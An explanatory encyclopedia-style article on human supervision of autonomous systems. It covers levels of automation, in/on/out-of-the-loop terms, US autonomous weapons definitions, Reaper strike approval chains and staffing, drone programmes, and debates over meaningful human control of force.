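# Human supervision of autonomous systems in defence and civilian use

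## Loops, levels of automation and the human supervisor

In human supervision of autonomous systems, a machine does most of a job by itself while a person sets its task, watches it and steps in when needed. Armed forces supervise drones and missile defences this way. Companies do the same with driverless cars, delivery drones and software agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little prompting. A military supervisor also answers to a commander. Governments, campaigners and officers disagree about how much a human must decide before a machine uses force, and when. Some want a person in direct control of every attack. Others think a commander can decide in advance by setting limits. Still others doubt that having a person at the console guarantees control.

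Much of the vocabulary for this argument comes from engineering, including its central term, supervisory control. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) takes its definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. In supervisory control, a human operator interacts intermittently with a computer, receiving feedback and giving commands, and the computer runs the process or machine. This intermittent interaction distinguishes a supervisor from someone steering a car by hand, who must correct its drift continuously. A supervisor gives an instruction, and the computer does the continuous part for the next few seconds or hours.

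### One drone flight in layers

Suppose an air force sends an armed drone to find a mobile rocket launcher in a valley. The flight involves at least five jobs: keeping the aircraft stable, following a route to the valley, searching it, working out whether an object on the ground is the launcher, and deciding whether to attack. Cummings and colleagues arrange such jobs as nested loops. Guidance and motion form the innermost loop. Navigation is the next loop out and covers waypoints, arrival times and no-fly zones. The outermost loop is the management of the mission and the payload, meaning the sensors and weapons on board. Searching, identifying and attacking all belong to this loop, but it helps to treat them separately because computers now do very different shares of each.

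Because the loops are nested, a failure in an inner loop also causes the loops outside it to fail. A drone that has stalled, for example, cannot continue its search. An operator who has to fly by hand must therefore attend to flying first and divide their remaining attention between the route and the mission. Cummings and colleagues link numerous crashes of the Predator, a US drone that needed a crew of two, to operators who ran out of attention or attended to tasks in the wrong order. Operators also have a fourth task alongside the three loops, checking that the aircraft's systems are healthy, which they tend to neglect when busy.

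Computers long ago took over the innermost loop, which holds the aircraft's heading, altitude and airspeed by comparing its actual state with the intended one and correcting the difference. Cummings (2014) points out in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that an aircraft's sensors measure that difference very reliably and that a computer can respond in microseconds. A human has a lag of about half a second between seeing and moving, and struggles to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Computers are less successful at planning routes. Software can find the quickest path between two points, but it accounts only for the variables its designers included, and bad weather or a moving enemy can make that path poor or useless. So the supervisor sets the route, or at least approves it and can still change it, and the computer flies it.

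Searching works similarly. The supervisor marks out an area, and the computer flies a pattern over it and points the camera. The boundary has moved most in identification. In 2007 Cummings and colleagues thought that decisions in the outermost loop needed a kind of judgement that automation in general could not supply. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects whose tasks include identifying targets automatically, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). People have mostly kept the choice to attack. In its *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service judges that weapons that make this choice alone are not yet in widespread development.

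Sheridan listed five roles for the supervisor, which Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) apply to military robots in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*. The same roles roughly describe the supervisor's work on the drone flight. Before take-off, the supervisor *plans* which parts of the valley to search and what to avoid, then *teaches* the computer by entering the plan in a form it can execute. During the flight, the supervisor *monitors* the drone and *intervenes* if it wanders or the plan turns out to be wrong. Afterwards, the supervisor *learns* from what happened and plans the next flight better. Chen and colleagues add that the need for monitoring and intervening depends on how good the planning and teaching were. When a flight goes well, the supervisor may hardly intervene at all. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described posts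 that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in a particular action. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot take the action until a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time.

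People often apply these labels to whole machines ("a human-in-the-loop drone"), which causes a lot of confusion because one aircraft can fall under all three on a single flight.

| Function | What the computer does | What the supervisor does | The human is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising the aircraft | Corrects attitude and speed many times a second | Nothing, for any single correction | Out of the loop |
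| Following the route | Flies from waypoint to waypoint | Watches the track and can redirect the drone | On the loop |
| Searching the valley | Flies the pattern and aims the camera | Watches and can move the search elsewhere | On the loop |
| Identifying an object | Marks it as a probable launcher | Confirms or rejects the label before anyone relies on it | In the loop |
| Attacking | Prepares the shot and guides the missile after release | Approves the target, without which nothing happens | In the loop |

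The dispute over autonomous weapons concerns the bottom of the table, and hardly anyone objects to the first row. The entries can change without any change to the software. If the radio link drops while the drone is following its route, the supervisor goes from on the loop to out of the loop.

The line between on the loop and out of the loop is the hardest to draw. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area but that a commander can switch off. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop because it selects and fires at targets without help, and treats the difference between the two classes as one of degree. By the definitions given here, the commander is on the loop only if they can see a mistake coming and reach the switch before the gun fires.

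### The ten levels and the four stages

Three categories are coarse, and engineers had a finer scale before the argument about weapons began. It first appeared in a 188-page review of how people operate the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance, by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, gives the motive: people at the time tended to think that a system was either automated or it was not, and the two engineers wanted to show the steps between. In the condensed form that most later writers use, the scale runs like this:

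| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports to the person |
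| 8 | The computer acts and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer acts and reports only if its program calls for a report |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

One decision in the drone flight is which vehicle in the valley to attack, and the camera might have picked up forty of them. At level 3 the software shows the operator the three that most resemble a launcher. The operator picks one, or none, and does the rest. At level 5 the software selects one vehicle and prepares the shot, but it fires only if the operator presses a button. If the operator is busy with something else, the launcher drives away. At level 6 the screen may look almost identical except for a countdown, and the software fires when the countdown ends unless the operator stops it. At level 7 the operator learns about the shot after it has happened.

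Engineers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". Cummings and colleagues describe a drawback of each. Management by consent can overload operators with requests, because the system needs their approval before it acts. Management by exception reduces that workload, but operators may stop checking what the computer proposes. The US Army used management by exception for its Patriot missile-defence system in the Iraq war, and operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement.

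Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop. Level 6 is the clearest example of a human on the loop. From level 7 upwards, the system acts before giving any notice, so a person can intervene only if the action lasts long enough to be interrupted. This is possible with a search pattern but not with a gunshot.

The condensed list leaves out parts of the original. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the 1978 report and found a three-page table with one column for the human's actions, another for the computer's, and arrows showing which steps depended on which. At level 6 of the original, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the condensed version allows only "a restricted time to veto". Fifteen seconds would meet the condensed wording but hardly the original. Sheridan and Verplank also limited the scale, in its title,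 to "a single elemental decisive step", so a drone's level has to be given for a particular step. It may be at level 10 for balance and level 4 for targets. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels, which he had never meant as a guide to design. Johnson and colleagues are among those who think the scale does not capture how much person and machine depend on each other.

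Sheridan helped to fill one gap with *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can then choose a separate level of automation for each stage. On the drone flight, aiming the camera is part of gathering information, and labelling a vehicle as a launcher is part of analysing it. Choosing to attack is part of deciding, and releasing and guiding the missile is part of acting.

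The division shows differences that a single number would hide. For example, two drones might both require an operator to approve every attack. The first shows its operator raw, unlabelled video and automates everything after the operator has chosen a target. The second has software that sorts through thousands of images and passes on the one it rates most likely to show a launcher, after which the operator guides the missile by hand. Both have a human in the loop for the decision, but the second operator approves or rejects an image the software has chosen, without seeing those it discarded. Someone concerned about human control over force would want to know how much of the analysis the computer had done, as well as who approved the attack.

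### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), often cited as Directive 3000.09, and dates back to the directive's 2012 version. As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the meaning hardly changed because the directive defines an operator as a person.

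The definition depends entirely on target selection, not on how well the machine flies. Under the directive, a weapon that engages targets selected by an operator is *semi-autonomous*, even if the computer finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, brings them to the operator's attention, ranks the selected targets, times the shot and steers the missile in. The drone in the valley is semi-autonomous by this test. So is a "fire and forget" missile that homes in after launch, provided the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the selected target is the only one in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on.

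Under the directive, an operator can select a specific target group as well as a single object. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. If the operator tells the drone to attack the column now crossing the bridge, the operator has selected the target. If the instruction is to attack any launcher of a certain type that appears in the valley this afternoon, the drone selects the target, which makes it an autonomous weapon system even though its airframe and possibly its software are the same.

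It stays in that class even if it has a stop button. The directive has a subcategory, the *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system, for weapons designed so that an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service matches the categories to the loop terms: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons a human out of it. The *Warfare* entry, however, equates "semi-autonomous" with *on* the loop. Its example is a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a human has picked, which would be an in-the-loop weapon under the directive. Readers of articles about weapons should therefore check which sense of "semi-autonomous" the writer is using.

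No internationally agreed definition exists. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the lack of agreement on what the phrase means has become a serious gap as the Pentagon adds AI to its weapons. Writers still cite the American wording most often, and the following sections use it.

### Command, control and mission command

A drone operator seldom decides the drone's mission alone. The chain of command is the line of authority from a country's political leaders through successive ranks of officers to the person at the console, with orders passing down and reports passing up. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires the people who authorise, direct or carry out the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. For the flight over the valley, these could be a general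 who approved armed drones for the operation, a mission commander who sent this one to look for the launcher, and the operator who watches the screen. A claim that a human decided on an attack could refer to any of the three.

Military writers usually treat "command and control" as one phrase, but the two words mean different things. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference using Australian doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower. It is authority over part of what a subordinate organisation does, and it concerns how orders are carried out. For example, command includes deciding that the launcher is worth destroying, and at what risk to the people living nearby, while control includes making sure that the drone arrives on time and stays clear of other aircraft.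 Engineers use "control" differently, to mean whatever steers a machine's behaviour from moment to moment, and this is its meaning in "supervisory control".

Armies also differ in how far down the ranks they spread the right to decide, and most combine centralised and decentralised command. Mission command is a decentralised approach in which the superior states the purpose and the limits and the subordinate chooses the means. It goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army, where officers called it *Auftragstaktik*. It is now NATO's overall philosophy of command, though member armies practise it quite differently. The superior's main tool is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. A company commander whose orders are to keep the enemy from crossing a river by nightfall, and who finds the bridge already destroyed, can move to guard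 the ford without asking. This works only if the superior trusts the subordinate's competence and both understand the problem in the same way. Hepworth and colleagues therefore leave open how many of the principles apply when the subordinate is a machine.

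## How armed forces supervise unmanned systems

The imagined drone over the valley resembles a real aircraft, the MQ-9 Reaper, which the US Air Force has flown in combat since 2007. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists a 66-foot wingspan, a flight time of 27 hours, a load of up to eight Hellfire missiles and a fleet of 182. The Reaper is old, and enemies have learned to shoot it down, with about a dozen lost over Iran. But the Air Force still depends on it. In May 2026 its chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, told Congress that no other platform had come close to the Reaper's number of strikes in the operation against Iran, according to IANS's *MQ-9 drones emerge as key US strike asset in Iran operations*.

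Two people operate a Reaper's controls. Many more, most of whom never operate the aircraft, help choose and check its targets, approve attacks and call them off.

### One Reaper strike from detection to release

A patrol starts with an order from a combatant commander, the general or admiral in charge of US operations in a region. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucential combat air patrol capabilities* traces that order to a squadron's director of operations, who has to find a qualified crew. An air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the flying for the combatant commander, decides where the aircraft goes and what it does there. A small crew near the airfield controls the take-off and climb over a direct radio link, then hands the aircraft by satellite to a second crew in the United States. Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* describes this handover and the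 second crew's jobs.

The pilot, an officer, flies the aircraft and commands the mission. The sensor operator, an enlisted specialist, aims the cameras and the laser that guides the missiles. A mission intelligence coordinator tells them both about weather, terrain and threats. A group of imagery analysts in another building watches the live video. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they discuss what they see in a classified chatroom and type notes onto the images while talking to the sensor operator and the air operations centre. So the crew relies partly on these analysts to identify what is on the ground. Clausen, who worked for the wing's public affairs office, writes that the analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, but gives no error rate.

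What happens when someone finds a target depends on the kind of strike. Thompson, in *Cleared hot*, an Air Force article from the years when the older MQ-1 Predator still flew alongside the Reaper, distinguishes two. In a *deliberate* strike, staff at the air operations centre have already vetted the target, estimated the likely harm to civilians and settled the legal questions before the crew gets the job. In a *dynamic* strike, the target turns up during the flight and all of that has to happen while the aircraft circles. Most of the wing's strikes were dynamic, and they went like this:

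1. The crew finds what it believes is a valid target and tells the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), a specialist working with the ground forces who directs air strikes.
2. The JTAC takes the request to the ground force commander, the officer whose operation the strike would support.
3. The ground force commander works with a targeteer, who estimates the harm to nearby people and buildings, and with a judge advocate, a military lawyer. The lawyer's concern is the law of armed conflict, including proportionality: whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain.
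4. If the commander is satisfied, they ask for approval from the first one-star general above them.
5. The JTAC sends the pilot the plan of attack in a standard nine-line format, and the pilot briefs the sensor operator on how the crew will deliver the weapon.
6. The JTAC confirms the target and clears the crew to attack. The crew runs its checklists and the pilot squeezes the trigger. The sensor operator then holds the laser on the target until the missile hits.

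The sequence can take a few minutes or several hours. The lawyer and the targeteer advise, and the two commanders decide. The JTAC passes the decision on and the pilot carries it out. If either commander, the JTAC or the pilot refuses, the missile is not fired.

The JTAC is mainly responsible for stopping a strike after approval. Before release, the JTAC can call an abort, and the crew resets and waits for a new clearance. After release, the JTAC can still order the sensor operator to move the laser, which guides the missile to a spot where it will hurt nobody. This works only if someone notices the problem and tells the sensor operator in the seconds before the missile hits. By the definitions in the first section, humans are in the loop until the crew fires and on the loop for the last few seconds.

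Little of this is specific to drones. Thompson's officers stress that the procedure comes from close air support, the doctrine for attacking targets near friendly troops, and that fighter and bomber crews follow it too. The Reaper gives its crew more time, because they can watch one person or building for hours before anyone has to decide whether to strike. Its video travels by satellite, so senior officers can see what the crew sees.

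Policy determines how senior the person approving a strike must be, and the required rank has changed. Thompson reports that a one-star general approved dynamic strikes in that period. Under President Obama, killings of named terrorism suspects required the president's approval. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* describes a process in which that approval gave Joint Special Operations Command, the military's counterterrorism headquarters, 60 days to hit the target. The president therefore decided up to two months before the strike, without seeing the camera footage from the day, and people lower in the chain had to judge whether the moment was right. This matters for rules about human control because the most senior approver may not be the person who pays closest attention to the particular attack.

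### The people behind one patrol

The Air Force plans in units of *combat air patrols*. One patrol keeps an aircraft over an area around the clock, with crews changing in shifts and a fresh aircraft replacing the one that has to land. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the staff for 24 hours of this. Added up by job, the list comes to 212 people:

| Job | People |
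|---|---|
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Video analysis crew | 30 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |

Ten of the pilots and ten of the sensor operators fly the mission itself, so keeping each of the two seats filled takes ten people. The rest handle take-off and landing. An older count in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people per patrol. The two totals probably differ in how much of the support staff they include, and neither is recent. Clausen put the number of patrols at 60 a day in 2016, which would have required about 10,000 people even at the lower figure.

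According to the same magazine item, a patrol by the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a larger, unarmed surveillance drone, required about 260 people, about 160 of them imagery analysts. Drones that collect more data need more people to analyse it, however well they fly themselves.

This limits how far the Reaper's recent upgrades can reduce staffing. The aircraft can now take off and land automatically, and one operator can control up to three of them. The Air Force had tried something similar with the Predator, but Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, judged that it had limited success. They also warned that the control stations of the time already had difficulty supporting one vehicle. Even if the new version works much better, automatic take-off and landing would remove the need for perhaps eight of the 212 people, and sharing pilots between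 aircraft would remove the need for a few more. The mechanics and analysts would still be needed until someone automated their work too.

### Other places to put the supervisor

Armed forces are using or testing several ways to supervise unmanned systems. One is the Reaper's arrangement, with a crew on another continent and a general in the approval chain.

| Machine | Who supervises | From where | Who can authorise fire |
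|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Pilot and sensor operator, backed by analysts | Control station in the United States | For a dynamic strike, a one-star general |
| Small attack drones in Ukraine | A crew of a few soldiers | A shelter near the front | Usually the crew's own unit |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft (not yet in service) | A fighter pilot | The cockpit of another aircraft | Intended to be the pilot, within orders set beforehand |
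| US Army ground robots (trials) | Soldiers | A control vehicle | A human directs the robot to fire; rank not fixed in public |

Ukraine's small-drone crews are the furthest from the Reaper's model. A typical crew has a pilot in video goggles, a navigator with a map and often a second drone's video, and someone who prepares the batteries and explosives. They work from a cellar or dugout some kilometres behind the front. The pilot steers continuously by hand, usually until the drone hits, so there is much less supervisory control than on a Reaper, although some newer drones can finish an attack after losing their link. Many crews belong to ordinary battalions and brigades. Others belong to the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of Ukraine's military set up in 2024. Officers at a unit's command post commonly watch the video and assign targets, which puts the decision several ranks below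 a general. Cheap drones attack single vehicles and soldiers all day, and the crews could not keep working if each attack needed Reaper-style approval.

The US Army has also long kept its drones close to the troops. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, compared the American services when the Air Force and the Army flew closely related aircraft. The Air Force flew the Predator from the United States, with officers as pilots. The Army flew the Gray Eagle from the theatre of war, with enlisted soldiers at the controls. They were led by warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. A Gray Eagle company had 128 people, including only one commissioned officer, for 10 to 12 aircraft. A battalion's team for the hand-launched Raven had two soldiers and three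 aircraft.

Both aircraft could work over a satellite link, so technology did not force the choice. The Army wanted a drone unit to belong to the commander it supported, who could then redirect it as the fight changed. The Air Force could send a patrol to whichever region needed it most. Norton also found that the Navy had the pilots of its crewed helicopters fly the uncrewed Fire Scout helicopter as an extra duty, largely because ships are short of beds.

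#### Drones that take orders from a fighter pilot

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that the US Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. It has ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. According to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), they should begin entering service around the end of the decade, with at least 500 in the inventory by 2032. The programme is therefore still in testing in 2026.

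In October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a prototype FQ-44 drone in flight. The pilot sent high-level tactical commands, and software on the drone turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. In earlier test flights, the supervisor was on the ground. Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* describes one such flight, in which an operator sent mission-level commands to the FQ-42 prototype for more than four hours. The F-22 pilot had to supervise the drone while also flying the fighter.

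It is hard to tell how much the test proved, because it involved one drone and the Air Force has not said which manoeuvres or combat tasks the drone performed. People in and around the programme have suggested ratios of three to eight drones per fighter, but Trevithick notes that it is unclear how many the Air Force currently expects.

The Air Force says it wants higher-level tactical decisions to stay with the crewed aircraft. At a conference in December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, spoke of the person "responsible for making lethal decisions about where to point, what to shoot". That sounds like a human in the loop for each target. Compared with a dynamic Reaper strike, the decision would fall to someone of much lower rank, since fighter pilots are mostly captains and majors, and they would have much less time to make it. Cropsey was worried about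 workload, saying that operators already faced more than they could handle in real time and that connecting every sensor risked "drowning people in the data". An overloaded pilot could still approve each shot with little idea of what they were approving.

#### Robots on land and at sea

Ground robots are at an earlier stage. In a 2022 trial at Fort Hood, Texas, soldiers ran 12 armed or scouting robots from six control vehicles. Osborn (2022), in *Army Test Fires .50-Cal and Javelin Anti-Tank Missile From Emerging Robot*, reports that the robots were to find and track targets themselves but fire only when a human directed them to. The supervisors share the battlefield with the robots, so they have a strong interest in sending the robots ahead but are also within reach of whatever the robots find.

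The Army later planned to put ground and air robots into a regular unit alongside soldiers. Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* gives the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, as the target for the first such platoon. An officer in the Army office behind the plan said the goal was for machines, rather than soldiers, to make first contact with the enemy. Much of the Army's interest in uncrewed boats is in carrying supplies. A resupply boat raises the same questions about routes and radio links as an armed one, but nobody has to authorise it to fire.

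### Project Agincourt and the planned command

The organisation above these crews is also changing, at least in the United States, where the change so far consists of one working office, one planning team and a large proposal.

In mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes under a single manager, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, who answers to the deputy secretary. The manager's office, which is now operating, took charge of existing bodies such as the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. According to the National Law Review, the office will probably stay small and guide funding and planning, while the Army, Navy and Air Force continue to do most of the buying.

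On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at Quantico, Virginia. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime, would lead it. The command would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over money and equipment that normally belong to a service such as the Navy. Project Agincourt, the one-year effort to prepare for the command, is led by Owen West, who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Strasiser is second in charge, an unusual position for an enlisted man in the design of a four-star headquarters.

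The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable:

- by 4 December 2026, tell the services what to do about robotics career fields;
- by 31 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers;
- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which a new organisation can start doing a basic version of its job.

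Meeting the last date depends partly on the law. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation by statute, but the National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days, as happened when President Trump re-established Space Command in 2019. That seems right for the command itself. But its commander would need Senate confirmation, and its special budget and buying powers, which are most of the reason for creating it, may need new legislation. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 includes a different version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and career fields but more limited buying powers. The full Congress has not adopted it.

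The services have started to reorganise. According to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026), Hegseth said in October that each service would set up a component command, its own headquarters under the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The Army's acting secretary had already ordered an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October, along with autonomous units in branches from aviation to engineering. Most of the units have yet to be formed.

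The published plans for the "Autonomous Warfare Command" are mostly about supply, not about deciding when autonomous weapons fire. Its mission, according to the memo, is to build, sustain and adapt cheap unmanned systems with industry. Under an October letter from West and Strasiser, reported by the news site MeriTalk, combatant commanders would choose their own mix of machines, and the Pentagon would use results from exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity. These plans leave strike approval with the chain of command that runs through the combatant commander, but they could affect supervision indirectly. If buying decisions and money move closer to front-line units, as Hegseth intends, those units will also have more say over how much their machines do alone, and software may change faster than anyone can retrain the people watching it.

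The career fields may matter more to the person at the console. Hegseth promised new military occupational specialties, the job categories that determine a soldier's training and promotion, for what he called autonomous warfighters. Details are scarce, but the Army had a narrower plan in 2024. Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS* describes a warrant officer post, then awaiting approval, that would begin in special operations forces. These technicians would plan robotic operations, fit them into the larger battle and manage a stock of expendable machines. More senior technicians would advise commanders on using them.

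A warrant officer post would not address the lack of a drone specialty for commissioned officers, which Norton noted in 2016. The Army then had drone specialties only for enlisted soldiers and warrant officers, so a commissioned officer could command a drone company, or approve what it did, without ever having been trained to operate a drone.

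## The view that people must keep direct control over each use of force

Many campaigners, lawyers and governments want the law to require that people keep real control over each use of force, whatever the weapon and however capable its software becomes. Reaper drone crews work in a similar way, firing only after a commander has approved the target and the pilot has squeezed the trigger. Supporters usually call the standard *meaningful human control*. The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase in a 2013 report on UK policy, according to *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). In 2014 it was a major theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons, although it had no agreed definition.

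Horowitz and Scharre, who were not campaigners, proposed a three-part definition of meaningful human control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to be sure the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must be good enough to ensure effective control. An operator could arguably meet all three conditions without approving every shot, and supporters of the standard disagree about whether that is enough.

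### The legal, moral and practical arguments

The legal argument begins with the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, respect proportionality and take feasible precautions. These are judgements about a particular attack. Suppose an officer judges that a launcher on an empty road is worth a missile, and at noon sends the drone over the valley with orders to destroy any launcher it finds that afternoon. At three o'clock the drone finds one parked beside a clinic. Nobody has weighed the harm of attacking it there, because nobody knew it would be there. Article 36 (2024) made the general point, in comments on a draft text for the UN talks, that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

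The officer also cannot hand the duty to the drone, because the law binds states and people, not machines. Even governments that oppose a treaty accept this. The point appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons that records provisionally agreed wording.

What this view requires depends on what counts as one attack. A commander who orders an artillery barrage weighs the harm once, for a whole area. Launching the drone for an afternoon could likewise count as one attack, or each missile it fires could count as a separate attack. Horowitz and Scharre cite the philosopher Peter Asaro for the stricter reading, that the law already implies human judgement in every individual decision to use lethal force. Britain and Canada disagree. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*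 (2026), a machine-generated transcript of the expert talks, Canada's delegate says that people can take the necessary steps before or during an attack, through direct or indirect control.

The moral argument does not depend on how the law is interpreted. After a UN vote in 2023, Egypt's representative argued that even if an algorithm could determine what is legal, it could never determine what is ethical, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Weighing civilian deaths against a military gain is a moral decision as well as a legal one. People who make this argument think that, however accurate the software becomes, the decision should be made by someone who understands what a death means and can hesitate or refuse.

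Some soldiers make a similar case from experience. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but the fire went to the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. The example partly counts against relying on human judgement, and Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome, but still argues that AI computes and does not judge. Soldiers, for example, use context to work out whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

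That is partly a claim about what software can do, and it will weaken as software gets better at interpreting such scenes. The moral argument draws more support from what Ramos did after the mistake. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Ramos applies the argument only to close combat on the ground and thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause errors.

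The practical argument is that users of a weapon must be able to anticipate and limit its effects, but a weapon that picks its own targets reacts to whatever its sensors detect. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, argues that such weapons are by definition less predictable than others, which makes it hard to guarantee the quality of states' legal reviews of new weapons. Horowitz and Scharre add that a failure could, in theory, lead an autonomous weapon to attack a large number of wrong targets.

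Singapore's delegate replied at the 2026 talks that the legal test is what effects a user can expect, and that it does not require perfect prediction. That seems right, and it makes unpredictability a matter of degree. Testing and tight limits can reduce it. The argument from unpredictability therefore supports banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest, but it does not show that a person must approve every shot.

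### Approving every attack or setting tight limits

The strong version of the view requires a person to approve every attack, so the drone may not attack a launcher until someone has looked at that launcher. The weaker version lets a machine choose among targets if a person has set tight limits on the type of target, the place and the duration, and can intervene. For example, an officer might allow the drone to attack up to two launchers of a given type, in one uninhabited part of the valley, between two and four o'clock, while an operator watches and can call off the attack.

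Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, set out a demanding form of the strong version. He adapted the engineers' levels of automation to the choice of targets and reduced them to five levels of human control:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
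| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, even though it keeps a human in the loop, because people who receive a single recommendation tend to accept it without looking for reasons to doubt it. His level 1 requires the commander to know what is happening in the target area at the time of the attack, have time to think about whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might harm, and be able to abort it quickly. A dynamic Reaper strike comes close to this standard. The Patriot crews who had only seconds to veto an engagement were at level 4.

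The large organisations mostly ask for less than Sharkey does, except when the target is a person.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the 2026 talks that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los “robots asesinos”* lists the two kinds of autonomous weapon the ICRC wants to ban: those whose effects users cannot adequately foresee or control, and those that target people directly. If states adopted the second ban, a person would in effect have to select every human target.

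For other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross wants limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. It would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out a house that soldiers are using, which is a lawful target only until they leave, because a machine might strike it afterwards. None of the limits is given as a number, as the Red Cross itself points out for area and time, so two governments could accept the same rule and apply it very differently.

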